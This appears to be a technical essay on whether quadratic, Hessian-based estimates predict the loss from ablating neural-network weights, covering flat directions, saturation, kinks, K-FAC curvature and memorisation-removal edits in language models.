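A network with more hidden units than its task requires can have higher-order directions even when it solves the task exactly. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) studies networks whose hidden units square their inputs and which are trained to match a teacher network with fewer units. It distinguishes flat directions along which the network still solves the task exactly from directions that are flat only in the Hessian, along which the loss changes at higher order.

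Suppose the input has 20 dimensions, the teacher has 3 units and the student has 10, so the student's weights form a 10 × 20 matrix W. The student's output is proportional to $\lVert Wx\rVert^2$ and depends on the weights only through $W^\top W$. If the inputs are varied enough, 143 of the 200 directions in weight space are flat, but the set of exact solutions has only 24 dimensions. The other 119 flat directions make the spare hidden capacity respond to input directions that don't affect the teacher's output. Moving a distance t along one of them changes the student's output by an amount of order t². No correction to the weights can cancel this change, because for inputs along those input directions, Wx is zero at the solution and so is the output's gradient. The loss therefore grows as t⁴.

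This supports the second premise but does little to support the conclusion about ablations. The sum of the squared weights is the trace of $W^\top W$, which does not change at first order in any flat direction. Setting any nonzero weights to zero lowers that sum at first order, so such an ablation is never flat in this network. A parameter component can be flat, but only if part of another component cancels it in the trained weights.

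### The loss along straight lines

Line scans test the quadratic prediction more directly than an analysis of eigenvectors does. In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) moved the weights of a digit classifier along individual eigenvectors and compared the training loss with its quadratic approximation. The classifier was a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with about 3.3 million weights. Each move was a multiple α of the gradient's component along the eigenvector, with α reaching 0.1 in one set of scans and 1 in another.

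Along the steepest upward-curving direction, the approximation stayed acceptable up to α = 1, although it somewhat overestimated the change. Along the direction of most negative curvature, it broke down beyond about α = 0.05. Parabolas fitted to the loss along each eigenvector had consistently higher curvature than the Hessian gave. This is weak evidence that the Hessian underestimates ablation damage, because the scans left out more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues near zero, which are the relevant ones here. The example scans also came from the 50th training step, long before anyone would ablate the network. In addition, the distance moved at a given α varies by direction, and where the gradient is small, even α = 1 is a short move.

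Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, found the opposite error. They trained three larger image classifiers, VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, until the loss had almost stopped falling, then measured the loss along the gradient direction. Near the minimum, it grew more slowly than a quadratic function, and the quadratic approximation held only within a very small radius. A wider scan of VGG11 showed a narrow, sharp well inside a broad, flatter one. By that stage of training, gradient descent was oscillating across the well, so these scans probably describe steep directions.

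Higher-order terms can thus reduce the damage as well as add to it, as they do when an ablation removes a whole path of linear layers. The only exceptions are directions with exactly zero curvature, along which they can never reduce it. If an ablation moves the weights along both steep and flat directions, it could do less damage than predicted along the steep ones and more along the flat ones, and the two errors could partly cancel.

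Settling the matter would require moving a trained network along single low-curvature eigenvectors, by the length of a typical ablation, and comparing the measured behavioural loss with the quadratic prediction. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published this comparison, so the most direct evidence for the second premise is missing. *Landscaper* (2026) instead maps the loss along the steepest eigenvectors, and *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization* (2026) also restricts its probes to them. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) scans along random directions and finds basins that widen as models grow. The curvature along a random direction is close to the average over all eigenvectors, and the steepest eigenvectors contribute most to that average.

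*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) plots the loss along the eigenvector with the lowest curvature, but does so on a line of saddle points. Its experiment moves the weights only 10⁻⁵ along that eigenvector to see where they go from there. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) discard many low-curvature directions at once and warn that the resulting weights can lie far from the region where the Hessian approximation is accurate.

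Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, move trained networks a long way through low-curvature directions, but not in a straight line. At each step they move a short way in a direction where the behavioural loss has very low curvature, then use a few steps of gradient descent to undo any change in the outputs. This corrects for higher-order increases in the loss. If too much loss remains after the correction, they recompute the Hessian.

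These walks kept accuracy above 99.9% in 64-unit recurrent networks trained to remember three bits, but changed how the networks stored the bits. The original networks stored each of the eight possible memories as a fixed point of their activity. After one walk, the activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, yet the outputs stayed the same. Some trained networks are therefore surrounded by large connected sets of nearly equivalent weights, as one would expect if many of their flat directions are free or belong to curved valleys. The walks do not measure how much the loss would rise after a straight move of the same length without corrections.

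The best indirect evidence may be a result that surprised Scherlis and Belrose (2025) in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They estimate the volume of weights that behave like a trained network by picking random directions and measuring how far the weights can move before the KL divergence reaches a threshold, usually 0.01. Random sampling almost always misses the directions in which the weights can move farthest, so they used curvature to favour flat directions. If the divergence were quadratic, the full Hessian would be the ideal guide. In a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, the full Hessian hardly improved on random sampling, while its diagonal helped a great deal.

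Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the locally flattest directions may not quite be the longest ones. This would happen if higher-order terms raised the loss along low-curvature eigenvectors, but errors in the estimated eigenvectors could also produce the mismatch, and the researchers cannot explain why the diagonal does so much better. The diagonal's success is mildly reassuring for someone who ablates single weights, because it suggests that low curvature along a weight's own axis is a better guide to distance than low curvature along an eigenvector.

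They also varied the threshold for Pythia 31M, a small language model, and the estimated volume grew as it would if the divergence were purely quadratic. Most of the directions were typical random ones, so this result is again better evidence about the average curvature than about the flat directions.

The quadratic approximation can do well over the distances that weights move in training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 150 million weights, then restarted training from saved checkpoints with the loss replaced by a quadratic approximation. From checkpoints in the first half of training, the predicted fall in loss usually stayed within 10% of the true fall for less than 1% of the run. From the checkpoint at 90% of the run, it stayed within 10% for at least another 8.4% of the run. The learning rate was falling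 by then, so the weights probably moved less. An ablation can move the weights much further, and in a direction that training would not move them.

### Small curvature instead of none

One objection to explanations based on singular learning theory is that exact flatness is unstable. It depends on exact equalities, such as two parts of a network having the same effect, and a slight change in the data or weights destroys them. A realistic network would then have many small curvatures but few that are exactly zero.

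Meterez and colleagues' language model fits this picture as far as they could measure. Its curvatures fall off gradually, with no sign of a sudden drop to zero. When directions are ranked from most to least curved, the curvature of the Gauss–Newton matrix is almost inversely proportional to rank between roughly the 100,000th and the 10-millionth. The method can measure curvatures down to about 1/1,500,000 of the largest. Most of the model's 168 million directions (a count that includes its embeddings) fall below that limit, so they could be exactly flat or only very nearly flat.

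This instability matters little for an ablation, because a quartic term can account for nearly all the damage even when there is also a tiny quadratic term. The second premise can therefore still hold in a weaker form, with nearly flat directions instead of exactly flat ones.

The second part of the objection is that even an exact singularity may have no visible effect at realistic scales. Consider a network with one input, h hidden units and a target of zero that computes $\sum_i a_i\tanh(w_ix)$, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped activation function. When all the weights are zero, the Hessian is zero. The loss near that point depends on how close the sums $\sum_i a_iw_i$, $\sum_i a_iw_i^3$ and so on are to zero, since these sums multiply successive odd powers of x.

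With Gaussian inputs, one can split the output into Hermite polynomials, which contribute to the loss separately. If the incoming weights are no larger than 1, the degree-$k$ polynomial's contribution falls roughly as $e^{-\pi\sqrt k}$. With $n$ data points, contributions well below $1/n$ have no visible effect, and a sampled learning coefficient is at most about half the number of remaining contributions.

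Setting all the outgoing weights to zero solves the task, which suggests a coefficient of h/2 for h hidden units, or 64 when h is 128. Sampling could return that value only if at least 128 polynomials mattered, which would take about 10²² data points. The large-data limit therefore seems irrelevant.

However, h/2 is only an upper bound, and a poor one. If the incoming weights are small, the high powers of x are negligible and only the first few sums need to cancel. Requiring j of them to cancel gives the bound

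$$\lambda \le \frac{h+j^2+j}{4j+2}$$

for every whole number j. With 128 units the best choice is j = 11, and the bound is about 5.7. About a dozen polynomials are then enough, which by the same estimate takes a few million data points instead of 10²².

The correction weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The best bound grows as √h/2, so for 10,000 units the estimate is back up to about 10¹⁹ data points. The size of the gap also depends on the activation function. With linear units, only the first sum matters and the coefficient is 1/2 at any width, so the limit can be informative at ordinary data sizes. In an ablation, too, a higher-order term can be too weak to do noticeable damage.

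### Whether training stays near degenerate points

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* examines how stochastic gradient descent (SGD) behaves near degenerate points, where some of the curvature is zero, in models with one or two weights. Each model's output is the input multiplied by a polynomial in the weights, and the training data are noisy.

With one weight and two minima, one sharp and one degenerate, runs could move from the sharp minimum to the degenerate one if the learning rate was high enough and the sharp minimum was sharp enough. Batch size mattered much less. When both minima were degenerate to different degrees, no run left the less degenerate one during the simulations, although the Bayesian posterior comes to favour the more degenerate one.

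The two-weight models had a line of minima with one especially degenerate point on it. If the loss curved upward across the line, random batches kept pushing the weights off it, and the slope beside the line then carried them towards that degenerate point, though they slowed considerably as they approached. If the loss was flat to second order across the line as well as along it, the runs stopped near the line and stayed spread out along it.

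This stickiness follows from the output gradients. For the usual losses, the gradient on a single example is $J(x)^\top$ times a vector that depends on the output and the target, so its component along a direction v contains the factor J(x)v. If v is flat on all the training data, this factor is zero for every example, and no batch can move the weights along v, whatever the targets are. Weight decay can still move them along v, and so can training in other directions if it changes the output gradients enough to give v some curvature.

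The same reasoning applies to free directions, curved valleys and higher-order directions, so stickiness gives no reason to expect one kind more than another. It suggests that a network that reaches a higher-order direction may stay near it. We cannot tell from models with two weights whether large networks reach such directions at weights that contribute to what they compute.

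## Other reasons a flat estimate misses damage

An ablation can do far more damage than the quadratic prediction suggests even in a network with no higher-order directions. This happens when a nonlinear function is saturated, or when a ReLU unit switches on partway through the ablation. The prediction can also be near zero for a part of the network that works on only a few inputs, though it may then be correct. The second derivatives that give the quartic coefficient are of little or no use in all three cases.

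### Saturation

A nonlinear function is saturated where its output barely responds to its input. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which often serves as a gate, rises from 0 to 1 and is almost level at both ends. Suppose a network has a single weight w = 10 and its output is σ(w), about 0.99995. Setting w to zero lowers the output to 0.5, so the behavioural loss is about 0.25. But the slope of the sigmoid at 10 is only 0.000045, so the linearised output falls by just 0.00045. The quadratic prediction is the square of that, about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the true loss is about 1.2 million times as large.

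Higher-order terms barely help. Near its upper end the sigmoid is approximately 1 − e⁻ᶻ, so lowering the weight by s lowers the output by about e⁻¹⁰(eˢ − 1). Squaring this gives the loss:

$$e^{-20}\left(s^2+s^3+\tfrac{7}{12}s^4+\tfrac14s^5+\dots\right).$$

At s = 10, the terms are as follows.

| Order | Term | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |
| 3 | 0.0000021 | 0.0000023 |
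| 4 | 0.000012 | 0.000014 |
| 5 | 0.000052 | 0.000066 |
| 6 | 0.00018 | 0.00024 |

Each term is larger than the one before. The fourth-order estimate is about 70 times larger than the quadratic prediction but still about 17,000 times too small. Expanding the output instead of the loss is not much better. The estimated fall in output reaches 0.45 at ninth order, overshoots to 0.81 at fourteenth, and takes about a hundred terms to settle within 1% of the true value. If the ablation had moved the gate to −1, the series would not have converged.

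The prediction also gets worse as the weight grows. At w = 20, the prediction is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, but setting the weight to zero still raises the loss by 0.25.

One test for a saturated gate is to remove only half of the weight. At w = 5 the loss is 0.00004, about 1/5,600 of the full damage, whereas a quartic loss would give 1/16. This test works less well for mildly saturated gates. For a gate at 4, removing half the weight does 1/23 of the damage, which could easily be mistaken for quartic growth. Recomputing the gate exactly and linearising only the rest of the network is more reliable. If this brings the estimate close to the measured loss, the gate caused the underestimate.

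### Saturated attention in language models

Each attention head in a transformer uses a softmax to turn a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The scores are dot products of vectors called queries and keys. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that when only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score, so the calculation for the gate applies directly. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has changed by about log(1/α), which is about 7 for a weight of one in a thousand and 14 for one in a million.

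Kramár and colleagues studied *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value on an altered prompt. The method multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation. Like the quadratic prediction for weights, it relies on first derivatives, so saturation affects both. In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, many of the components it ranked much too low were queries and keys that could change an attention weight considerably. Recomputing the softmax and using gradients only for the later steps greatly reduced these errors. This correction takes less computation than two runs of the model.

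Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, in *EAP-GP*. They moved the activation on one of its 32,491 internal connections in a straight line from its original value to its altered value. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They also scored all the connections with three methods, kept the top 2.5%, and replaced the activations on the rest with those from altered prompts. The table shows how much of the full model's performance remained on two tasks, naming the recipient in a sentence about two people and completing a range of years.

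| How the method uses gradients | Recipient | Years |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 56.9% | 96.3% |
| Average over a straight path | 62.4% | 97.6% |
| Average over a path chosen to avoid saturation | 80.1% | 99.8% |

The choice of method mattered much more for the first task. But saturation may not explain the whole improvement, because the third path also goes through activations that the straight path never reaches.

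Attribution patching can also fail for other reasons. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a GPT-2 attention head with a true effect of 0.765 and a gradient estimate of 0.174. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404, closing 39% of the gap. For the gate at 10, the same correction would close less than 0.5% of the gap in the output, so this head does not behave like a deeply saturated gate.

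In another model, Pythia-410M, adding the second-order term raised the error on the recipient task for the five most important heads from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five steps and recalculating the derivatives at each step lowered the error to 18%. The same method works for the gate, because the later steps start where the sigmoid is steeper. Five steps from w = 10 to w = 0 give an estimated loss of 0.20, close to the true 0.25.

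Stepping along the path also does not require knowing where the saturation is. The saturation may be far from the component under study. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and the curvature of the model's output with respect to that neuron.

A small gradient in an attention layer can also come from redundancy. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the gradient of an output z with respect to the score $a_j$ as

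$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the attention weight on position k and $g_k$ is the derivative of z with respect to that weight. Suppose that two positions carry the same information and each has a weight of almost ½. Lowering one score shifts attention to the other position, so the output hardly changes and the small gradient is correct. As with the two redundant parts, the damage appears only when both are ablated, because attention then shifts to positions with different information.

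### Kinks

With a saturated gate, the derivatives at the trained weights are tiny but still contain some information. With a ReLU unit they can all be exactly zero, as they were for the sixth bias of the 5-gon. Let the output be ReLU(x − 2), where the −2 is a bias and the inputs are 1 and −1 equally often. The unit is off on all the data, and small changes to the bias leave it off. Removing the bias completely gives ReLU(x), which is 1 on half of the inputs, so the loss is ½. If one removes only a fraction t of the bias, the loss is

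$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{for } t\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt] \tfrac12(2t-1)^2 & \text{for } t>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Removing only half of the bias therefore does no damage.

Singular learning theory assumes that the loss is analytic. An analytic function that is constant along part of a line is constant along the whole line, so if every derivative of the loss in some direction were zero, moving any distance in that direction would leave the loss unchanged. The loss above is not analytic, so a long move could still raise the loss.

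Averaging over a continuous range of inputs smooths the kink without making the loss analytic. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) compares ReLU(x − b) with ReLU(x) for inputs spread evenly from −N to N. Working out the average squared difference gives

$$L(b)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{b^2}{2}-\dfrac{b^3}{3N} & \text{for } 0\le b\le N,\\[8pt] \dfrac{b^2}{2}-\dfrac{b^3}{6N} & \text{for } -N\le b\le 0.\end{cases}$$

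The second derivative is continuous at b = 0, so the Hessian exists there, but the third derivative jumps from −1/N to −2/N.

In *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) avoid this problem by proving an upper bound on the free energy instead of an exact formula. For bounded inputs, the coefficient of log n in their bound is half the number of weights in the network that generated the data, so adding spare layers or units to the model does not raise the coefficient. The proof uses settings of the weights where all the spare units are off, so small changes to those units' weights have no effect.

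In the first hidden layer of that construction, negative biases keep the spare units off, so removing the biases could switch the units on. In later layers, the incoming weights are also negative and the activations they multiply are never negative, so removing only the biases would leave the units off. Whether an ablation is safe depends on what keeps a unit off, which can't be determined from its zero derivatives.

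Smooth activation functions have a similar problem, which is saturation. At an input of −5, the slope of GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is about −0.000007, while the ReLU's slope is zero. GELU is analytic, but its derivatives at that point are still a poor guide to how it behaves after a large change in the input.

One can test for kinks by repeating the ablation while holding every ReLU unit in its original on or off state for each input. In the example, this keeps the output at zero and removes all the damage. Counting the units that switch is less informative, because many may switch without contributing to the damage.

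### Averaging over inputs

The quadratic prediction can be near zero and correct even when the removed part is important. Suppose that removing a part changes the output by 1 on one input in a thousand and has no effect on the others, and that the output is linear in the part's weights. The predicted and actual losses are both 0.001. Removing a different part might change every output by about 0.03 and give the same loss. The two parts matter equally for average performance, but without the first, the network fails on the inputs that need it.

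Stored facts may often be of this kind. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Removing it should change only the outputs that depend on that fact. Averaging might also explain some of the loss of memorised text when Merullo and colleagues removed a language model's low-curvature components.

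The quadratic prediction averages $\lVert J(x)\delta\rVert^2$ over the inputs, so the simplest remedy is to look at the individual values before averaging. For the rarely used part, one value in a thousand would be 1 and the rest 0, while every value for the other part would be 0.001.

This works only if the data include an input that uses the part. If one input in 1,000 uses it, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the predicted and measured changes in loss are both zero. A sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. For rarer behaviour, it is better to search for relevant inputs than to sample at random.

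Some methods for splitting up a network's weights define the importance of each piece separately for each input. Braun and colleagues used gradients for this, and noted that a saturated softmax can make gradient scores unreliable. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradients with ablations. The method trains a small network to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. The changed network has to reproduce the original outputs, while a penalty pushes g towards zero.

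The random numbers cover both partial and nearly complete ablations, so this procedure also tests for saturation and kinks. If the method wrongly gave the gate at 10 an importance of zero, one draw in five would bring it below 2, where the loss is more than 0.01. For the ReLU bias, half of the draws would switch the unit on. Random draws are less likely to find damage that requires a particular combination of ablations. In their later work on a small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also search adversarially for the ablations that do the most damage.

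### Telling the causes apart

The estimate can miss damage for more than one reason in the same ablation. For example, a rarely used part may contain a saturated gate, so the predicted damage is too low even for the inputs that depend on that part. It therefore helps to compare predicted and measured losses input by input before applying the other tests.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
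| Half the ablation does about 1/16 of the damage | Quartic growth | Add the second derivatives of the outputs; the estimate should come close to the measured loss |
| Damage is tiny at first, then rises much faster than a fourth power | Saturation | Recompute the saturated function exactly, or recalculate the derivatives at several steps along the path |
| The loss is exactly zero for part of the way, then rises | Kink | Hold every ReLU unit in its original state; the damage should disappear |
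| Predicted and measured average losses are both small, but a few outputs change greatly | Averaging | Examine the loss on each input, using data that include the rare cases |

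## What low curvature means in a weight decomposition

A curvature-based decomposition splits a network's weights into parts and orders them by the curvature of the loss. The parts with the lowest curvature can still be in use. When Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature parts from a language model, the model lost some of its abilities. This result does not show that the quadratic prediction is wrong, because low curvature can still be above zero and the curvature came from an approximation with errors of its own.

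### K-FAC

The full Hessian is too large to compute even for a single weight matrix of a language model. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million weights, so its Hessian has 5.6 trillion entries. *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates this Hessian with about 10 million numbers. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training.

Let W be the matrix, a the activation vector that enters it, and g the gradient of the log-probability of the model's output with respect to Wa. Adding a small matrix D to W changes the log-probability by $g^\top Da$ to first order. The Fisher matrix averages the square of this change, so the curvature along D is

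$$\mathbb E\big[(g^\top Da)^2\big].$$

K-FAC turns this into a list of parts in three steps.

1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record two matrices: A, the average of $aa^\top$, and G, the average of $gg^\top$. The program draws each output at random from the model's own predictions, so it needs no correct answers.
2. Assume that a and g are statistically independent, so that the average of a product equals the product of the averages.
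3. Find the eigenvectors $u_i$ of G, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the eigenvectors $v_j$ of A, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$. For the matrix $D=u_iv_j^\top$, the curvature is then $\mathbb E[(g\cdot u_i)^2(a\cdot v_j)^2]\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$.

Each matrix $u_iv_j^\top$ measures how much of $v_j$ the input contains and adds that amount of $u_i$ to the output. These matrices form an orthonormal basis for all matrices of W's shape.

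K-FAC's independence assumption causes the largest errors for rarely used mechanisms. Suppose $a\cdot v$ and $g\cdot u$ are both 1 on the same one input in a thousand and 0 on all others. The true curvature along $uv^\top$ is 0.001, but K-FAC estimates it as $0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$, which is a thousand times too small. An exact Fisher matrix would give the right value, so this error doesn't come from higher-order terms. K-FAC as used here also ignores the cross terms between different weight matrices, so it doesn't capture how removals in two layers reinforce or cancel each other.

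### Removing low-curvature parts from OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues write W in this basis as the sum of the matrices $C_{ij}u_iv_j^\top$, where $C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j$ is the coefficient of the pair (i, j). They call $\lambda_i\mu_j$ the pair's *curvature mass*. Their edit keeps pairs in descending order of curvature mass until they account for 60% of the total, and sets all other coefficients to zero. This ablation moves W along a straight line, and its parts are the removed pairs.

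They applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 32 layers, after collecting A and G on about 20 million tokens of text. The edit changed two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. To measure recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced exactly the next 48. The share of passages it recited fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For the endings of historical quotations, which were not used to choose the layers, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

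Other abilities suffered less.

| Task | Share of the original score retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

On one word problem, the edited model reproduced every step of the original solution but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It recalled common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, about as well as before, but its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

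Perplexity, the exponential of the average training loss per token, rose from 19.04 to 22.84 on a separate collection of text, so the loss rose by log(22.84/19.04), or about 0.18 nats.

### The loss that the curvature predicts

Because the pairs are orthonormal eigenvectors of the K-FAC approximation, the quadratic prediction for the edit is a simple sum:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{removed}}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,C_{ij}^2 ,$$

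added up over the six edited matrices. It has the same form as the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage, with eigenvectors in place of single weights.

The curvature mass leaves out the factor $C_{ij}^2$, which measures how far the ablation moves the weights. A pair with curvature 0.01 and coefficient 10 has a predicted loss of 0.5, while a pair with curvature 0.5 and coefficient 0.1 has a predicted loss of 0.0025. Because the edit selects pairs with low curvature, it would remove the first and keep the second. One can therefore infer little about the predicted damage from a pair's place at the bottom of the list without also knowing its coefficient.

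Merullo and colleagues do not report this sum, although the edit already uses every number in it. The rise of 0.18 nats is not quite the right figure to compare it with, because K-FAC approximates the curvature of the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, whereas perplexity compares the predictions with actual text. The researchers also measured perplexity on a different collection of text from the one that supplied A and G. The two kinds of loss can disagree. For example, BalancedSubnet, a rival method that trains a mask over individual weights, left OLMo-2 with a slightly higher perplexity (23.59) than this edit did, but kept the ranking of likely next tokens closer to the original (0.97 against 0.91, where 1 means no change).

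The effect was starker in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on a tenth of the images. The classifier memorized most of those labels. Removing low-curvature parts cut its recall of the wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, while its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The outputs changed a great deal, but the loss against correct labels on new images would probably have fallen.

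### Other explanations for the damage

Without the predicted loss, one cannot tell whether higher-order terms contributed to the damage in OLMo-2. The edit removes up to 40% of the curvature mass. If all the coefficients were the same size, its predicted loss would be up to 40% of the prediction for deleting the six matrices, which is not near zero. K-FAC may also have underestimated the curvature of rarely used pairs.

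Merullo and colleagues attribute the loss of recitation to averaging. Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorised example curves sharply, but in a different direction for each example. Merullo and colleagues suggest that these directions largely cancel in the average, though they are in fact diluted, because the Fisher matrix averages squares, which cannot cancel. The quadratic prediction could therefore still be accurate on the memorised passages themselves.

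The model's predictions also change less than the fall from 99.9% to 3.4% suggests. Suppose the edited model has a 6.8% chance of leaving the memorised passage at each token and never returns to it. It then completes all 48 tokens 3.4% of the time. The same assumption implies that it gets at least three quarters of the way 7.9% of the time and that 72% of the average continuation is wrong. Merullo and colleagues measured 8.8% and 70% for closely related quantities. Changing about one prediction in fifteen is therefore enough to explain the fall.

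Curvature may not have been essential to the result. An edit that dropped small singular values from the matrices of layer 21, without using any gradients, reduced recitation to 3.0% for training text and 17.5% for quotations, at a perplexity of 22.49. But in a smaller model with a billion weights, the curvature-based edit did better on quotations, leaving 27.7% of them intact, compared with 39.6% for the edit without gradients.

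### Predicted and measured loss in fine-tuning

A later study, *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), does compare a K-FAC prediction with a measured loss, though for fine-tuning instead of ablation. It adapts a language model to a new task while trying to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. For each weight matrix, it takes enough of the leading eigenvectors of A and G to hold a fraction γ of the total for each. It then removes any part of the update that reads from or writes to those eigenvectors. A larger γ restricts the update to flatter directions.

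The goal of one experiment was to remove facts about a group of invented authors from a Llama model with 3 billion weights and keep the facts about the others. The table compares the KL divergence on the facts to be kept with the K-FAC prediction for the same change in weights.

| Learning rate | γ | Predicted | Measured | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0000000058 | 0.039 | 6.7 million |
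| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.000000091 | 0.074 | 0.8 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.0000000005 | 0.013 | 25 million |
| 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.0000000036 | 0.041 | 11 million |

This looks like the failure expected from the argument about flat directions, but the loss grows too slowly to fit. At γ = 0.5, the higher learning rate multiplied the prediction by 16. A quadratic loss would have grown by the same factor and a quartic loss by about 250, but the measured loss less than doubled. The comparison is rough, because training at another learning rate changes the direction of the update as well as its length, but it does not support quartic growth over this range.

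The scale of A and G depends on how the program averages gradients over tokens. A constant error in the scale of either could explain much of the gap but not the slow growth. The loss may already have been levelling off at these distances, or K-FAC may miss the directions that account for most of the change. Xiao and colleagues note that the quadratic model gives smaller values than the measured divergence, and emphasise that the two rise and fall together.

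The curvature was still useful for choosing directions. Unrestricted fine-tuning produced a divergence of 0.62 on the facts to be kept, compared with 0.15 for an update confined to low-curvature directions. When updates were confined to random or high-curvature subspaces of the same dimension, the model lost general ability at the largest learning rate and still forgot less of what it was meant to forget. So low curvature can indicate which of two directions is safer even when the predicted loss is wrong by a factor of millions.

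However, the update has to stay in those directions. *CrispEdit* (2026) also uses K-FAC to find low-curvature directions, but it projects the gradients, rather than the finished update, onto them. In Xiao and colleagues' test, its divergence was 0.75, higher than with no restriction. They point out that optimizers such as Adam rescale each coordinate of a gradient separately, which moves the weights out of the low-curvature space.

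### Weak inputs and weak responses

The curvature $\lambda\mu$ can be small because the input rarely contains much of v, which makes μ small, or because later layers barely respond to u, which makes λ small. The quadratic prediction doesn't distinguish between these cases, but ablation affects them differently.

Removing a pair with coefficient C changes the output of its layer by $C\,(a\cdot v)$ along u. This is exact for any C, because the layer multiplies its input by W before applying any nonlinearity. Consider two pairs with C = 1. If the first has λ = 1 and μ = 0.000001, removing it typically changes the layer's output by 0.001. If the second has λ = 0.000001 and μ = 1, the typical change is 1. Both have a predicted loss of 0.0000005. After the first removal, the later layers receive almost the same input as before, so a linear approximation to their response should usually be good.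 After the second, they receive a very different input, but λ describes only their response to a small change. Redundant parts of the network can make λ small, as can a saturated function in a later layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues, in their work on degeneracy, propose describing a network's activations in new coordinates, the *interaction basis*. They want a description that stays the same when the weights change but the network's function does not. The basis is meant to leave out directions that the activations never use, which come from linear dependence among a layer's activations. It is also meant to leave out directions to which the outputs do not respond at first order, which come from linear dependence among the gradients passed back to that layer. They expect what remains to have fewer interactions between adjacent layers and therefore to be easier to interpret.

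Leaving out an activation direction is safe on the data if the activations along it are exactly zero. For small activations, Bushnaq and colleagues give a rule for how far the weights can move. If the activations along the direction have a root-mean-square size of σ, moving the weights that act on them by t changes the loss by roughly (tσ)², ignoring any amplification by later layers. The weights can therefore move about √ε/σ before the loss changes by ε. With σ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that distance is 100, so removing weights of ordinary size should do little damage on average. However, an activation of 1 on one input in a million and 0 on the rest would also give σ = 0.001, so the largest activations are worth checking too.

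A zero gradient doesn't limit the size of the second derivatives, even when the length of the weights is known. Someone who leaves out a direction because the gradient along it is zero therefore has to run the ablation to find out whether leaving it out was safe.

Bushnaq and colleagues also identify a source of flat directions that involves neither kind of linear dependence. They call ReLU units *synchronised* if they are on for exactly the same inputs. A block of k synchronised units behaves like part of a linear network, so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. This gives k² flat directions, or 100 for a block of ten units. Some of these directions are shears, which add a positive multiple of one unit's incoming weights to another's and correct the outgoing weights to match. A shear does no damage however large the multiple is. Rescaling a unit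 instead follows a curved valley, so a long straight move along the valley's tangent changes the outputs. Two attention heads with identical attention patterns give flat directions of the same kind.

### Decomposing gradients

The behavioural loss has zero gradient at the trained weights, so a method that decomposes gradients needs a different loss. In *local loss landscape decomposition*, Chrisman and colleagues compare the output on one input with the output on another, chosen at random. With squared error, the gradient for inputs x and r is

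$$2\,J(x)^\top\big(f(x)-f(r)\big).$$

The method learns a set of directions in weight space such that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each gradient. It restricts the directions to low rank within each weight matrix to keep them simple and the computation manageable.

A direction v with J(x)v = 0 on every input is perpendicular to all these gradients, so nothing in the method selects for it. In the example of the redundant parts, J is zero, so there is nothing to decompose. The method can therefore show how far first-order effects extend, but not mechanisms that act only at higher order.

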